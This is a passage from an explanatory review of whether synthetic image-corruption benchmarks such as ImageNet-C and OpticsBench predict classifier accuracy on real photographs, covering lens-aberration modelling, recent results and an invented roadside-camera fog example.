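Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting on the screen but much better on paper. The ResNet-50 in the last row ranks ninth of the 12 networks on the first suite and fifth on the second. It beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 11.0 points on the first suite and 11.6 on the second. This seems to contradict the fine-tuning experiment, but the network also had more training data, so the source of the gain is unclear. A network's rank can thus differ between two suites from closely related studios, and agreement with either suite wouldn't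 show that a synthetic score predicts accuracy on real photographs in general.

### Blur from imperfect lenses

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads every point of light into an even disk. Real lenses produce less regular shapes, such as the comet-like smear called coma, and often spread each color differently. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built OpticsBench to test classifiers on four groups of these lens faults. They calculated the faults from optical theory rather than measuring them on real lenses.

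The calculation starts with the light wave that a perfect lens would focus to a point. A lens fault delays parts of the wave by an amount *W*, which the researchers write as a sum of standard shapes $Z_n$, called Zernike polynomials:

$$W=\lambda\sum_n A_n Z_n$$

λ is the wavelength and $A_n$ sets the strength of each fault. A Fourier transform turns the delayed wave into the patch that a single point of light would make on the sensor. The program blurs the red, green and blue parts of the photograph with separate patches. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the patches at each of five levels until they were about as sharp as ImageNet-C's disk.

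Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on a million images. Accuracy under the lens blurs often differed from accuracy under the disk blur, and the networks' ranking changed with the type of blur. They conclude that disk blur is only a weak proxy for lens faults. In a separate experiment with 100 classes, they trained a ResNeXt-50 on the lens blurs. Its accuracy on OpticsBench rose by an average of 21.7 points, with the smallest gain on the disk blur, which was not used in training.

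This result shows that one simulated blur is an imperfect substitute for another, but it is weaker evidence about real cameras. Real lenses combine several faults, which usually get worse toward the edges of the picture, while OpticsBench applies one blur evenly. Its strongest blurs are also more severe than a lens would normally produce across a whole photograph. Blur profiles measured from a particular camera's lenses would make a better test for that camera.

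### How matters stood in 2026

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers. Fine-tuned networks led on ImageNet-A by 2.5 to 3.8 points in all three training runs and on ImageNetV2 by 0.1 to 1.2 points, but this ordering didn't hold on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C comparison is weak evidence because it used only one run of each kind. Other factors can also easily change the score. One network in the same paper rose from 64.5% to 70.7% on ImageNet-C just by completing its training schedule.

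When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ordinary images, its accuracy on a shifted set of real images improved without a significant loss on ImageNet. But images that are useful for training may still not give a trustworthy test score.

More careful image measurements alone won't close the gap. Becker and colleagues use their distortion measures to describe how much an image has changed, and warn against treating them as a measure of how hard the image is to recognize.

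### What would justify using a synthetic score

Suppose a road authority wants to use ImageNet-C's fog score to choose a classifier for its roadside cameras. The best test of whether the score predicts accuracy there would use labeled photographs from those cameras on foggy and clear days, with similar traffic in both sets so that fog is the main difference. Comparing the benchmark's fog with another simulation wouldn't be enough. The After Effects check on 3D focus blur has this weakness because it compares one simulation with another.

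The authority would then need to test many networks, including several with the same accuracy on clear days. In this invented example, all three networks have 85%:

| Network | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 66% |
| Q | 70% | 74% |
| R, trained to do well on synthetic fog | 76% | 67% |

R shows that the synthetic score fails to predict accuracy on real photographs for networks developed with the benchmark in mind, which P and Q alone would not reveal. Developers are most likely to offer such networks, so a fair check has to include them. Some should be new networks that played no part in choosing the synthetic test.

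To pick a classifier, the authority only needs the synthetic scores to rank the networks correctly. To estimate how many vehicles a classifier will miss, it needs the synthetic and real accuracies to match, and the results on real blur show that a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that. The comparison also needs enough real photographs to detect a small difference between networks. Suppose two networks are tested on 1,000 photographs, and on 100 of them only one network is right. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 1-point lead in real fog can't confirm a 1-point lead on the benchmark.

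The X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues is the closest example so far of a check on whether synthetic scores predict real accuracy. Its generated images predicted real results less well for mammograms than for chest X-rays, so evidence from one application is a poor substitute for testing in another.
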